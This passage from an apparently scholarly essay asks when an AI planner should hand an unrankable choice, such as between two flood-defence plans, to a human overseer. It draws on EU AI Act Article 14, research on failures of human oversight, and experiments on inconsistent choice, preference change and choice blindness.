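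Comparing individual complaints does not help either. Moving from plan A to plan B would lower the chance of protection by 50 percentage points for each of the 40 households and raise it by 50 points for each of the other 60. The complaints are therefore equally large, but there are more of them against plan A. A vote for plan B would give it an authority that the officer's pick lacks, but would not show that plan B was better.

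The right person to ask therefore seems to depend on who bears the consequences and who can speak for the people affected. A user should decide alone when the consequences are hers alone. When they fall on others, she needs authorisation from a body those people can hold to account, which might prefer to settle the question itself. In the flood case, the council should either decide how much risk to accept or expressly leave that decision to the officer. If one of the plans would send water into the next town, the council's permission isn't enough, because the people living there can't vote the council out.

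### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its rules are in Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as amended up to 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

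- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

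As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), sets the dates. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. High-risk systems already in use by the relevant date will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

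The flood planner might not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which gives examples alongside draft guidelines, lists as high-risk a system that uses live water levels to manage locks for road traffic when there is a risk of flooding. It excludes several systems that only forecast or advise, because they have no direct safety function. An AI that helps a town decide what to build seems closer to the excluded systems, although an AI that operated the floodgates might well be covered.

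Even where Article 14 applies, it requires less than the authority view does. It gives the overseer the power to refuse the AI's output and to stop the system, but it doesn't require the AI to tell her that its rule could not rank two options, or to let her choose between them. An AI that picked plan A at random and gave her a way to reject it could meet these requirements. The article also doesn't require her to represent the people affected.

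### How oversight fails

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, and compared the oversight they require with research on how people work with algorithms. The vast majority of that research suggests that people can't reliably provide it. Green concludes that the policies create a false sense of security. Agencies feel free to adopt flawed algorithms because a person oversees them, and when something goes wrong, agencies and their suppliers can shift accountability onto the junior staff who operate the system.

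The finding that people are poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes weakens the authority view less than it weakens the policies, which mostly rely on a person to catch those mistakes. The bail judges described earlier were meant to do this and usually failed. The officer can have the authority to choose between two undominated plans even if she is poor at finding faults, because choosing between them doesn't involve catching a mistake. But she would need to be good at finding faults to notice that the AI had left the historic village out of its description.

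Green's point about accountability is more serious. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from an AI that services loans, including proposals to freeze customers' accounts. If she works for eight hours without a break, she has 96 seconds for each. The book borrows Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone in her position, who takes the blame for a system's failure without the authority or information to prevent it. It argues that her approval doesn't transfer responsibility, because oversight under Article 14 is a control on the system and accountability under EU data protection law stays with the organisation.

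People's sense of responsibility also depends on how much choice the system leaves them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Participants could also reject them all, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

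Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt they had understood less and contributed less to causing it. They didn't hold the developer more responsible to make up for this. Having two actions was enough to restore the sense of responsibility, which didn't differ significantly between participants with two, four and six actions.

This gives the flood AI a reason to show the officer both plans instead of choosing one and asking her to approve it. But the participants were novices in a simulation, and the study measured how responsible they felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this difference by offering a pseudo-choice. For example, adding a hopeless plan to the officer's screen might make her feel that the decision was hers.

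### Blame for a pick

An officer who picks between two real options may still seem to take the blame without exercising any judgement. Faas and colleagues summarise the philosophy as typically requiring, for moral responsibility, that a person helped to cause the outcome and understood the situation well enough. The officer can meet both conditions while picking. She knows what each plan does, and the town builds plan A because she named it, but she has no reason for taking it over plan B.

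Others can therefore fairly hold her accountable for how she decided, including whether she read the plans, declared an interest or ignored an objection. It would be unfair to blame her for choosing wrongly merely because plan B failed, since everyone knew it had an even chance of failing.

The public may not respect this distinction, and the officer will know that. Plan B carries a 50% chance of a disaster and an inquiry in which she is named. Plan A leaves 60 homes exposed, but nobody can say that the defences failed to work as promised. She therefore has a reason to choose plan A that is unrelated to the town's good, which is to avoid blame. Making a person accountable can thus distort the decision they were supposed to legitimise. The town could reduce this pressure by recording in advance that both plans were acceptable and who had approved the list.

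Green's remedy would also move the main decision earlier. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. For the flood planner, the agency could state in its justification which outcomes the AI counts, which rule it uses and what happens when the rule can't rank two plans. The officer would then apply a public decision instead of substituting her own judgment for one. But no document can anticipate every plan, so she would still have to make some choices without guidance.

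### The cost of asking too often

Some systems make too many choices for a person to settle each one. At every time step, a driverless car's planning software selects a path by minimising a weighted sum of penalties related to safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that these weights express a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk, so a more careful system might be unable to rank the options in many of its choices.

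Suppose such a system selects a path ten times a second and can't rank the best options in one case out of a thousand. It would then hand the driver 36 choices an hour. The drone supervisors had up to seven seconds to answer, with the video stopped, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers nearly 200 metres in that time. Wang sees this danger in deferring every such choice to the driver, and thinks algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses probably have the same problem.

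Asking a person too often can also undermine the authority that asking is meant to secure. Like the loan reviewer, a trader who has to approve hundreds of unranked trades a day will soon be putting her name on decisions she has no time to consider. A user may therefore be less meaningfully accountable when an AI asks about everything than when it asks twice a year.

For fast decisions, people can exercise authority only in advance, by setting the weights or by approving a random pick for cases the weights don't settle. If no public body does this, the engineers who tune a self-driving car decide how to share risk between passengers and pedestrians, although nobody gave them that role. Wang suggests concentrating on systems that choose less often and less quickly. A town, for example, may choose its flood defences once in a generation and take months over it, so asking the council adds little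 delay. Wang leaves open whether we should always reserve some trade-offs for people, even if AI becomes able to make them.

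## Evidence on whether people choose the same way twice

If the flood officer's answer reveals a value she already holds, she should name the same plan when the AI asks again next week, as long as the plans and the facts haven't changed. If she is only picking, her answer may well be different. Since at least 1951, researchers have been giving people the same choice more than once. Almost everyone changes some answers, and researchers disagree about why.

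Repetition alone can't settle the matter. Habit can make picks look like a preference, Chang allows people to withdraw a commitment, and someone with a weak preference will sometimes act against it. On the authority view, it hardly matters whether the officer would decide the same way twice. Still, an answer that changes within a minute is poor evidence of a settled value.

### The same question three times in a row

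In most of the older experiments, questions were repeated far apart and without warning, so people might have forgotten their first answer or been in a different mood. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, added a stage that ruled out these explanations. They gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of lotteries, each pair three times, with other questions in between. Later they told the students that questions would be repeated three times in a row, and asked about seven of the pairs again in this way. In the first stage 90% of students changed at least one answer, and in the later stage 71% did.

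| Example of a pair | Changed when repeats were apart | Changed when repeats were in a row |
|---|---|---|
| $4.90 for certain, or $5.15 for certain | 0% | 0% |
| $4.25 for certain, or a 25% chance of $4.80 and otherwise 80 cents or less | 1% | 6% |
| An even chance of $0.50 or $4.50, or a lottery paying between $1.60 and $2.80 | 45% | 45% |

First-order dominance ranks only the first of these pairs. It doesn't rank the second, because the lottery might pay more than $4.25, yet almost no one changed their answer on that pair. People would presumably also be consistent when choosing between 99 guaranteed homes and plan B. Nearly all the changes came from four pairs like the last one, which Agranov and Ortoleva call hard because neither lottery is clearly better. On each of those pairs, between a third and a half of the students changed their answer.

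The 71% therefore overstates how erratic people were. Suppose every student had a stable preference on a hard pair but gave the wrong answer with probability e each time. The chance of three matching answers would be (1 − e)³ + e³, and a 45% rate of change would put e at about 0.18. That is close to the one-in-five error rate that removed about three-quarters of the information from the officer's answer in the earlier calculation. But the 45% would also fit a group in which 60% of students tossed a fair coin every time and the rest never changed their answer, since three tosses fail to all match three-quarters of the time.

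Two coders agreed on how to classify the written explanations of 52 students who had changed answers in the later stage. Of these, 41 said they had changed on purpose, and most of them mentioned hedging or diversifying. One wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try". Only one student reported being indifferent. At a separate point in the experiment, 29% of students were willing at least once to give up five cents to have a computer choose between two lotteries by tossing a coin.

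Hedging is a strange reason to vary answers here, because the experimenters paid for only one randomly selected round. If that round was one of three answered "safe, safe, risky", the student had a two-thirds chance of getting the safe lottery and a one-third chance of getting the risky one, rather than some of each. For someone who maximises expected utility, such a mix can't be worth more than the better lottery. Either these students departed from expected utility theory or they couldn't rank the lotteries and mixed their answers to avoid settling on one.

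None of the four views fully describes a deliberate mixer. She has a reason to vary her answers, but no reason to give the risky answer third instead of first. An AI that asks her only once will get just one of those answers and may mistake it for a preference.

Small payments don't seem to explain the result. Agranov and Ortoleva gave 26 Caltech students the hard pair from the table with ten times as much money at stake, and half of them changed their answer. Of 47 students who chose between $12 now plus $10 in two weeks and $3 now plus $22 in two weeks, 34% changed their answer.

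### How far the indecision extends

In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) later measured how much better one option had to become before people stopped mixing. They analysed the answers of 148 undergraduates who compared an even chance of $20 or nothing with a list of rising sure amounts. On each row, students set their chance of receiving the gamble, in steps of 10%, by entering a whole number from 0 to 10. About 72% chose a mix on more than one row. On average, these students began mixing when the sure amount was $5.30 and stopped when it reached $11.90.

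A tie could explain mixing in only one row. If someone keeps mixing as the sure amount rises by several dollars, she is behaving as the small-improvement test predicts for options she can't rank.

The gamble has the same structure as plan B. Multiplied by five, the range becomes roughly 27 to 60 guaranteed homes, which includes plan A's 40. Its lower end is close to the 26 homes at which the two utility functions used earlier began to give different answers. That match is partly luck, because homes aren't dollars, but a planner that treats A and B as incomparable is no more indecisive than many students are about money.

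The students leaned toward one option near the edges of the range. About half of them gave both options at least a 40% chance for some amounts, on average only those from $8.30 to $10.90. The students also answered the same question in the usual format, where they had to take either the gamble or the money on each row. Most of those who had mixed then switched to the money inside their own range. An analyst who saw only these forced choices would have calculated an exact degree of caution for each of them.

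But people may mix because they like mixing, not because they can't rank the options. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2019 study in which Cettolin and Riedl tried to separate the two explanations. Participants chose between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or left the decision to a random device. Half of them used the device more than once. In a follow-up experiment, about half of these repeat users were never willing to pay a small amount for it, while about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl concluded that the first group behaved like people with incomplete preferences and the second like people who want to randomise. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a person who can't rank two bets might also pay to avoid the decision.

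### Letting people say that they don't know

A more direct method than forcing a choice is to let people say that they don't know how they rank the options. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 if it was and $9 if it wasn't. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say that they didn't know. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters used them to predict which of two further gambles each person would prefer, and paid some participants accordingly. The experimenters ignored "don't know" answers when making the prediction, so participants who guessed instead risked making it less accurate.

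About 39% of participants said "don't know" at least once, and those who did said it in an average of 3.3 out of 50 comparisons. Across all participants, "don't know" was the answer in about 3% of comparisons.

Participants also seem to have understood the difference between gambles that were equally good and gambles they couldn't rank. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Pairs that people called unrankable differed more in their payoffs than pairs they called equal. In a separate test, the experimenters hid some payoffs or wrote them as complicated formulas, and "don't know" rose to between a third and a half of the answers.

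Missing facts explain little of this in the main experiment. People who were sure how likely a verb was were almost as likely to report a gap as people who weren't (36% against 43%). In another version, the experimenters stated the exact odds, and 37% of participants still reported at least one gap. These participants knew the odds but lacked a settled attitude to risk.

The same participants also answered every comparison without the two extra options, and forcing a choice made them less consistent. Their rankings formed a cycle (P above Q, Q above R and R above P) in 4.0% of the forced cases and 1.7% of the unforced ones. Counting cycles that include a declared tie raises the unforced figure to 3.3%, which removes most of the difference.

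Reversals were more common. In 14% of the comparisons where people had stated a clear preference when free not to, they chose the other gamble when forced, and 95% of participants did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that people have gaps in their preferences that they aren't aware of, because the pairs on which some participants reversed were largely the pairs that others called unrankable, with correlations of about 0.8. They accept that unstable preferences could produce the same pattern. Carelessness must also account for some of the reversals, because when one gamble paid more whatever happened, people stated a preference for it only 89% of the time.

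### Putting off the choice

Unlike gambles, consumer goods differ in kind. Costa-Gomes and colleagues showed people every possible set of two to five headsets, some from well-known brands and others with better features, and analysed the choices of 282 participants. One group had to choose from every set. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now" and decide at the end. Deferring cost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, which participants paid only if they won a headset. About a third of those allowed to defer did so at least once.

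In the forced group, 57% of participants made choices without any cycle, compared with 71% in the other group. But the other group made fewer choices, so they had fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the rate at which random choosers would have passed the same test, and the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to about 4. In a related experiment with lotteries, the two groups did not differ significantly overall.

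A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that forcing people to choose causes cycles. Among participants who described themselves as decisive, 70% of those forced to choose and 72% of the others avoided cycles. Among those who described themselves as indecisive, the figures were 47% and 78%. So forced answers are least reliable for the people who have the most trouble deciding, and those people could often have said that they were having trouble.

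Some apparent indecision may just be indifference. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people tick as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. Anyone who ticked everything on a menu might receive any item from it at random, which discouraged people from ticking worse options. The choices of 100 participants came reasonably close to maximising utility, and 83% of them were indifferent between at least two cards. However, the method assumes that people can rank the cards. Someone who ticked two cards because she couldn't compare them would look the same as someone who liked them equally.

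### Weak preferences or deliberate mixing

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, think most changes of answer have a duller cause. On their account people do have preferences, but the brain computes values with some noise. If lottery X is worth u(X) to a person and lottery Y is worth u(Y), she takes X whenever

u(X) − u(Y) + ε > 0,

where ε is a random error that differs each time. A large difference in value nearly always survives the error, but a small one often doesn't. Answers will therefore change most where the preference is weakest, even if nobody wants a mix.

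This could explain the first experiment's results, because the lotteries in its hard pairs were also the closest in expected value. They differed by at most 36 cents, compared with at least 75 cents in the easy pairs. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs, 30 of which lay between these two extremes. Each pair appeared four times, at scattered points. Students changed their answers on about 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of those in between and 1.5% of the easy ones.

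Next, for every pair of lotteries, the students chose an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries. A draw from the urn would decide which lottery they got. If a student had changed her earlier answers because she wanted a mix, her urn should match those answers. For example, a lottery she had chosen one time in four should get one ball. Students chose a mixed urn in 945 cases, and the urn matched their earlier answers in only 15% of them.

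Even someone who randomised afresh each time, with the odds of her urn, would match it exactly only about 40% of the time. But the raw counts show a deeper mismatch. In about 61% of the 945 cases, the student had given the same answer all four times. When a student's answers had varied, she then chose an urn containing only one of the lotteries about half the time. So when repeats are scattered and unannounced, most changes of answer don't look planned.

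Agranov and Ortoleva's main evidence comes from students who knew they were being asked the same question several times in a row, and the disagreement over this evidence is narrower. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people randomise when an experiment makes the option obvious, but suspect that announcing the repeats encourages them to. In their third experiment, which involved 221 people online and scattered the repeats, 84% of those who noticed the repetition said they had tried to be consistent, and only ten people mentioned hedging. Participants used a free coin toss in 12% of the choices that offered one, and a toss costing between 10p and 50p in about 4%.

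The weak-preference account does not easily explain choices in which one option dominates the other. A sure $4.90 and a sure $5.15 are close in value, so noise ought to reverse the choice quite often, but none of the students in Los Angeles ever changed their answer and only four of the 103 in Zurich did. On this point, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues favour a version that places the noise in the person's attitude to risk. In the flood model, the officer's exponent would drift a little from day to day. That could change her choice between plans A and B if her exponent is usually near 0.756, but it could never make her choose a dominated plan. Under this version, people change their answers only when neither option dominates the other, which is roughly what the experiments found.

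A better test would combine the two designs, with four announced repeats in a row followed by the urn. Someone who mixes deliberately and wants one ball in four to stand for an option could choose that option exactly once in the four repeats, and so match her urn nearly every time. Someone with noisy preferences would match it only by luck. Feldman and Rehbeck came close to this test in 2022, with three announced repeats and a separate task in which people chose their own mix. Results on the two tasks were correlated, but mainly because many people chose a single option throughout both. The small-improvement test would also help, since a modest bonus should settle most answers from someone whose preference is merely weak.

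The two explanations have different consequences for a coin toss. If the officer has a weak preference for plan A, she loses little when the coin selects plan B. If she can't rank the plans at all, her wavering doesn't show that the difference between them is small.

### Choices between values

In most of these experiments, the only difficulty is deciding how much risk to take for money. A few set one value against another. In one of their smaller tests, Agranov and Ortoleva asked 57 students to choose between two ways of paying themselves and two strangers. The first option gave each person $13. The second gave the student $17, one stranger $27 and the other $1, which is more in total but very unequal. When asked three times in a row, 42% of the students changed their answer, a rate similar to that for hard lotteries.

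People also seem more willing to toss a coin when the choice affects someone else. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, describe a study by Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher in which participants could keep €7.50, share €10 equally with another person, or toss a coin between the two. About a third chose the coin, compared with only 6% when the choice was between money and a mug, both for themselves. Participants may have seen the coin toss as a compromise between greed and fairness because it gave the other person some chance of getting money, a reason that doesn't apply to the choice between money and a mug.

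Choices about patients are closer to those an AI might hand over. McElfresh and colleagues, in *Indecision Modeling* (2021), asked people online to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive an organ. They argue that people can be undecided for several reasons, and they compared mathematical models of those reasons with the answers. Someone might hesitate because two patients are nearly identical, or because one is younger and the other has small children. A coin toss seems fine in the first case but much less comfortable in the second, so an AI would need to know why someone can't decide.

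Companies that train AI systems already collect many answers like these by paying annotators to judge which of two responses is better or safer, often using written principles. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl and colleagues point out that these principles sometimes conflict or fail to settle the matter, which leaves annotators with discretion, much like judges when the law doesn't decide a case. They warn that annotators may use this discretion arbitrarily, and that models trained on the resulting judgments develop their own ways of resolving the conflicts.

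The principles work here like an incomplete rule, and each annotator is in the flood officer's position. But disagreement between annotators doesn't show that they are picking. If one firmly put honesty first and another firmly put avoiding offence first, they would disagree constantly, though each would give the same answer every time. To find out whether an annotator is picking, a company would have to show her some of the same pairs again, preferably after she has forgotten them.

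### From small gambles to Sartre's student

The experiments are probably a fair guide to annotators, who also make many quick judgements about things that don't affect them much. They are a weaker guide to Sartre's student, who has weeks to decide. The students in Los Angeles typically took about ten seconds over a hard pair the first time they saw it, and some of their wavering might have disappeared with more thought. But Sartre's student could also think for weeks and keep changing his mind.

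People can be inconsistent even in high-stakes decisions about their own education. Agranov and Ortoleva report that 14% of applicants in a German university admissions system submitted rankings that contradicted each other, with no strategic reason to do so. The system asked for several rankings at once and used one at random, so applicants could mix their choices as the students did with lotteries. Still, the other 86% were consistent, and choosing between two universities doesn't usually involve abandoning anyone.

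Whether people face gains or losses may affect their willingness to randomise more than the size of the stakes does. Agranov and Ortoleva mention early results in which people who liked to randomise over gains disliked doing so over losses. Sartre's student stands to lose either his mother's company or his part in the war, and the flood officer may well think of the unprotected homes as losses. If the finding holds up, both would be less willing to toss a coin than experiments with prizes suggest.

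The student also can't hedge by giving different answers, because he will leave or stay only once. No one can repeat his choice under the same conditions. If a friend asks him again a month after he joins the Free French, he will probably say that he was right to go. By then he will have lived with the decision, and making it may have changed what he prefers.

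## Evidence on whether choosing changes or invents the preference

When the flood officer names plan A and the AI asks her why, she might answer that she wanted some families to be safe for certain. She may already have had that concern and been led by it to plan A, or she may have formed it while deciding, as Chang and Wang each think people can. She may also have named plan A for no reason and come up with the explanation afterwards without realising it. She could give the same answer in all three cases, and she might not know which one was true.

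The view that her answer reveals values depends on the first explanation, and the commitment view depends on the second. If the third is common, both views rely too heavily on what people say about their choices.

### Preference change after a choice

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. People rate a set of goods, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. For about 50 years psychologists mostly explained this with cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people feel uncomfortable when their actions and attitudes conflict. Someone who turns down a good thing can ease the discomfort by liking it less.

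Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the experiment would give this result even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, so a person who gives two items the same rating usually already likes one more. Her choice reveals which one, and she will tend to rate that item higher next time.

An experiment on young children shows how stable preferences can look like changed ones. The children chose between two of three items, then between the rejected item and the third. Call the items apple, banana and cherry. Of the children who chose the apple over the banana, only 37% then chose the banana over the cherry, compared with 53% of children who had been given an apple without choosing it. This difference could arise even if rejecting the banana didn't make children like it less. Three of the six possible orders of preference put the apple above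 the banana: apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana and cherry–apple–banana. Only the first puts the banana above the cherry. If all six orders are equally common, children with stable preferences who chose the apple would then choose the banana about a third of the time, which is close to 37%.

Chen and Risen then measured the problem in adults. They asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the two prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average. The other half chose after the second ranking, yet their prints still moved apart by 1.75 places. Because the later choice couldn't have caused that change, selection could account for about four-fifths of the apparent effect. The remaining difference of 0.45 places could not be distinguished from chance.

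Later experiments used this kind of control group, or made sure that the choice carried no information. In one by Sharot and colleagues, people saw nonsense letters flash up for two milliseconds, thought the flash showed two holiday destinations, and tried to choose between them. Afterwards they rated the destination they believed they had chosen higher than before, but not when a computer had made the choice.

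Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four experiments with suitable controls and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 that an earlier review had found. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 controlled studies covering 2,191 people and found an effect of 0.40. Choosing therefore seems to change how much people like things, though by less than psychologists used to think. However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment that found no change when participants had to compare the items directly.

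The effect also did not appear in a study of choices about money. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, used stochastic dominance to control people's first choices without deceiving them. They paired each of eight target lotteries with a plainly worse one for some participants and a plainly better one for others, and analysed the 586 people who never chose a dominated lottery. Each person then chose between each target and a new lottery, in pairs where neither lottery dominated the other. On average, people who had earlier chosen the targets chose them 6.05 times out of eight, and people who had earlier rejected them chose them 6.02 times.

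An AI could therefore probably ask the officer to confirm that plan A is better than a dominated plan without biasing her next answer. But the first choices in the experiment involved no trade-off, so people had nothing to justify. The experiment doesn't show whether choosing plan A over plan B would make her like plan A more.

If a mere pick can create a preference, asking her again next week is a weaker test of her values than it seemed. She might name plan A both times because picking it the first time led her to prefer it. Chen and Risen's objection has little force here. *When Flexibility Is Stable* cites a formal argument that the objection weakens as choices become more random, since a random choice reveals nothing about what the chooser already liked. The picking view could then be right about her first answer but wrong about her third, because by then she might have a preference.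 This does not affect the authority view, which does not depend on what she prefers.

### Defending the option one rejected

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested people's explanations more directly. They showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People objected in only 13% of these trials. In most of the others they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The team called this choice blindness.

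Other teams have repeated the result, but the number of people who notice the change depends heavily on when the experimenter asks. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10% of the changes at once and reported more than half afterwards. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* gives similar figures for eyewitness-style identifications, 19% at once and 61% at some point.

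Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people in choice blindness experiments notice that their choice has been swapped but don't say so. They ran a computer version of the experiment with 64 people, swapped eight of each person's choices, and afterwards asked everyone to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs.

| Pictures | Swaps that people mentioned at once | Unmentioned swaps that they identified later |
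|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs (41 people) | 56% | 83% |
| Black-and-white faces (23 people) | 60% | 29% |

Ten of the 41 people who saw colour photographs never mentioned a swap. Nine of the ten had assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. People's pupils also widened, typically a sign of surprise, when they saw a swapped picture. This happened even in trials where they raised no objection.

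This is strong evidence that the original figure of 13% understates how many people know what they chose. The evidence is weaker for faces than for photographs, and Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that people may have had different reasons for staying silent when a live experimenter was performing a trick. But their finding does little to restore confidence in the explanations, because the eight people gave reasons on request for something they had not chosen, whether they missed the swap or were being polite. An AI that asks the officer for her reason will probably get one too, but a fluent answer doesn't prove that the reason came before her choice.

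People also mentioned fewer swaps when they had been unsure of their choice, which seems worrying for an officer who can't rank her options. The similarity of the faces also mattered. Plans A and B are hard to rank but easy to tell apart, so the officer would surely notice if the AI thanked her for choosing plan B. She would be more likely to miss a swap between two long planning documents that differ in a few clauses. On the authority view, such a swap would be serious even if she defended the result, because the town would be building a plan she hadn't named.

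### Whether a lasting change is evidence of commitment

Chang's theory seems to predict some of these results. If the officer commits to the certainty of plan A, we might expect her to like the plan more afterwards, whereas someone who merely drifted into it should show no such change. If preferences shifted after a choice and the shift lasted for years, a defender of Chang might take this as evidence of commitment.

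Evidence that the change lasts is thin. Izuma and Murayama describe a study that tested people again after three years, but they doubt its control condition, in which the same people rated items, rated them again three years later, and only then made choices. The study also reported no significant difference between the two conditions at the second test. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes an experiment in Singapore in which people came to prefer the faces they had been led to believe they chose. The shift was present minutes later but gone after days or weeks.

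Even a permanent change in the officer's preference would be weak evidence that she had committed herself to an option, because preferences can also change without commitment. In Singapore, and in the experiment with nonsense letters, people's liking shifted towards options they had never chosen, so they can't have committed themselves to those options by choosing them. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports that choices also shape the preferences of infants too young to speak, who are unlikely to be committing themselves to a feature of a toy. Rationalisation would explain the officer's change at least as well as commitment would.

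A lack of lasting change wouldn't refute Chang either, because people can withdraw commitments and because her claim is about what the officer has reason to do, which a rating scale doesn't measure.

A better experiment would vary the way people choose. Researchers could ask some participants to settle on a feature they wanted to stand for, such as certainty, and ask others just to press a key. Everyone would then face a new choice involving the same feature. If only the first group favoured certainty in a later decision about hospital generators, they would have acquired a broader preference than a liking for plan A. That would support the idea that people can form a value by choosing, but it wouldn't decide between Chang's account and Wang's.

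### Letting a coin decide

These experiments concern art prints, faces and small sums. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, studied people struggling with decisions in their own lives. In January 2013 he opened a website where they could toss a virtual coin. Over about a year it recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Levitt uses "heads" for the result that told people to make a change. Two and six months later he asked them what they had done and how happy they were on a ten-point scale.

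The coin had some influence even on important decisions. People who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than people who got tails. Those who changed were happier, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways, so Levitt compared people by what the coin had told them. His estimates imply that, after six months, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier. If the coin affected happiness only through the 11 people in 100 whose behaviour it altered, each of them must have gained a great deal:

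0.24 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 2.1 points.

The margin of error runs from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. At two months he found no clear effect on happiness.

The participants were unusual. Most had heard of the project through Levitt's *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also willing to consult a coin toss about their marriage or job. The six-month result for important decisions is based on 2,874 replies, and people who had followed the coin toss were somewhat more likely to reply. Levitt checked whether happy people replied more often after heads and unhappy people after tails, which would have biased the result most, and found no sign of it.

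Under standard theory, people who are truly undecided should on average be equally happy either way. Levitt concludes that people are too reluctant to change, and *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020) quotes his rule of thumb that anyone who can't decide should choose the change.

Rationalisation might explain some of the result, since people who leave a job have a motive to be glad they did. But people who stayed also had a decision to justify. Friends and relatives also rated those who had changed as happier, although too few of them replied to allow the same comparison between heads and tails. By two months, making the change had already made people much more likely to say that they had decided correctly, though it hadn't clearly made them happier. This hints at rationalisation, but they may instead have foreseen the benefits.

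The study gives the picking view mixed support. Thousands of people were willing to toss a coin over a major decision, and those who made a change because of the toss were, on average, glad they had. But their indecision did not mean that the options would turn out equally well, so some of them had probably misjudged their options and were not simply facing a gap in their values. Happiness is only one value, though, and someone torn between a happier life alone and loyalty to a partner might leave, become happier and still rank neither life above the other.

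The study is less relevant to the flood plans, because Levitt left choices between two new options, such as two colleges, out of his analysis of happiness, and plans A and B are both new. A bias towards leaving things as they are would matter if the town had already approved one of the plans, because the officer might keep it out of caution and describe this as a preference. The study also doesn't test the commitment or authority views, because Levitt didn't ask whether people had committed themselves to their decisions, and all of them were entitled to decide.

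### Adding a third plan

A new option can change which of two others people choose, even if hardly anyone wants the new one. *Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) describes two ways this happens. In the attraction effect, the new option is worse than only one of the original two, and people become more likely to choose the one that beats it. In the compromise effect, the new option is extreme, and people become more likely to choose whichever original option is now in the middle. De Clippel and Eliaz counted both effects among the most robust violations of rationality, but researchers have since disagreed about how well the attraction effect holds when options are not described in numbers.

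Suppose the AI adds plan D, which has a 95% chance of protecting 35 homes and otherwise protects none. Plan A dominates plan D, but plan B does not, because D is more likely than B to protect any given number of homes up to 35.

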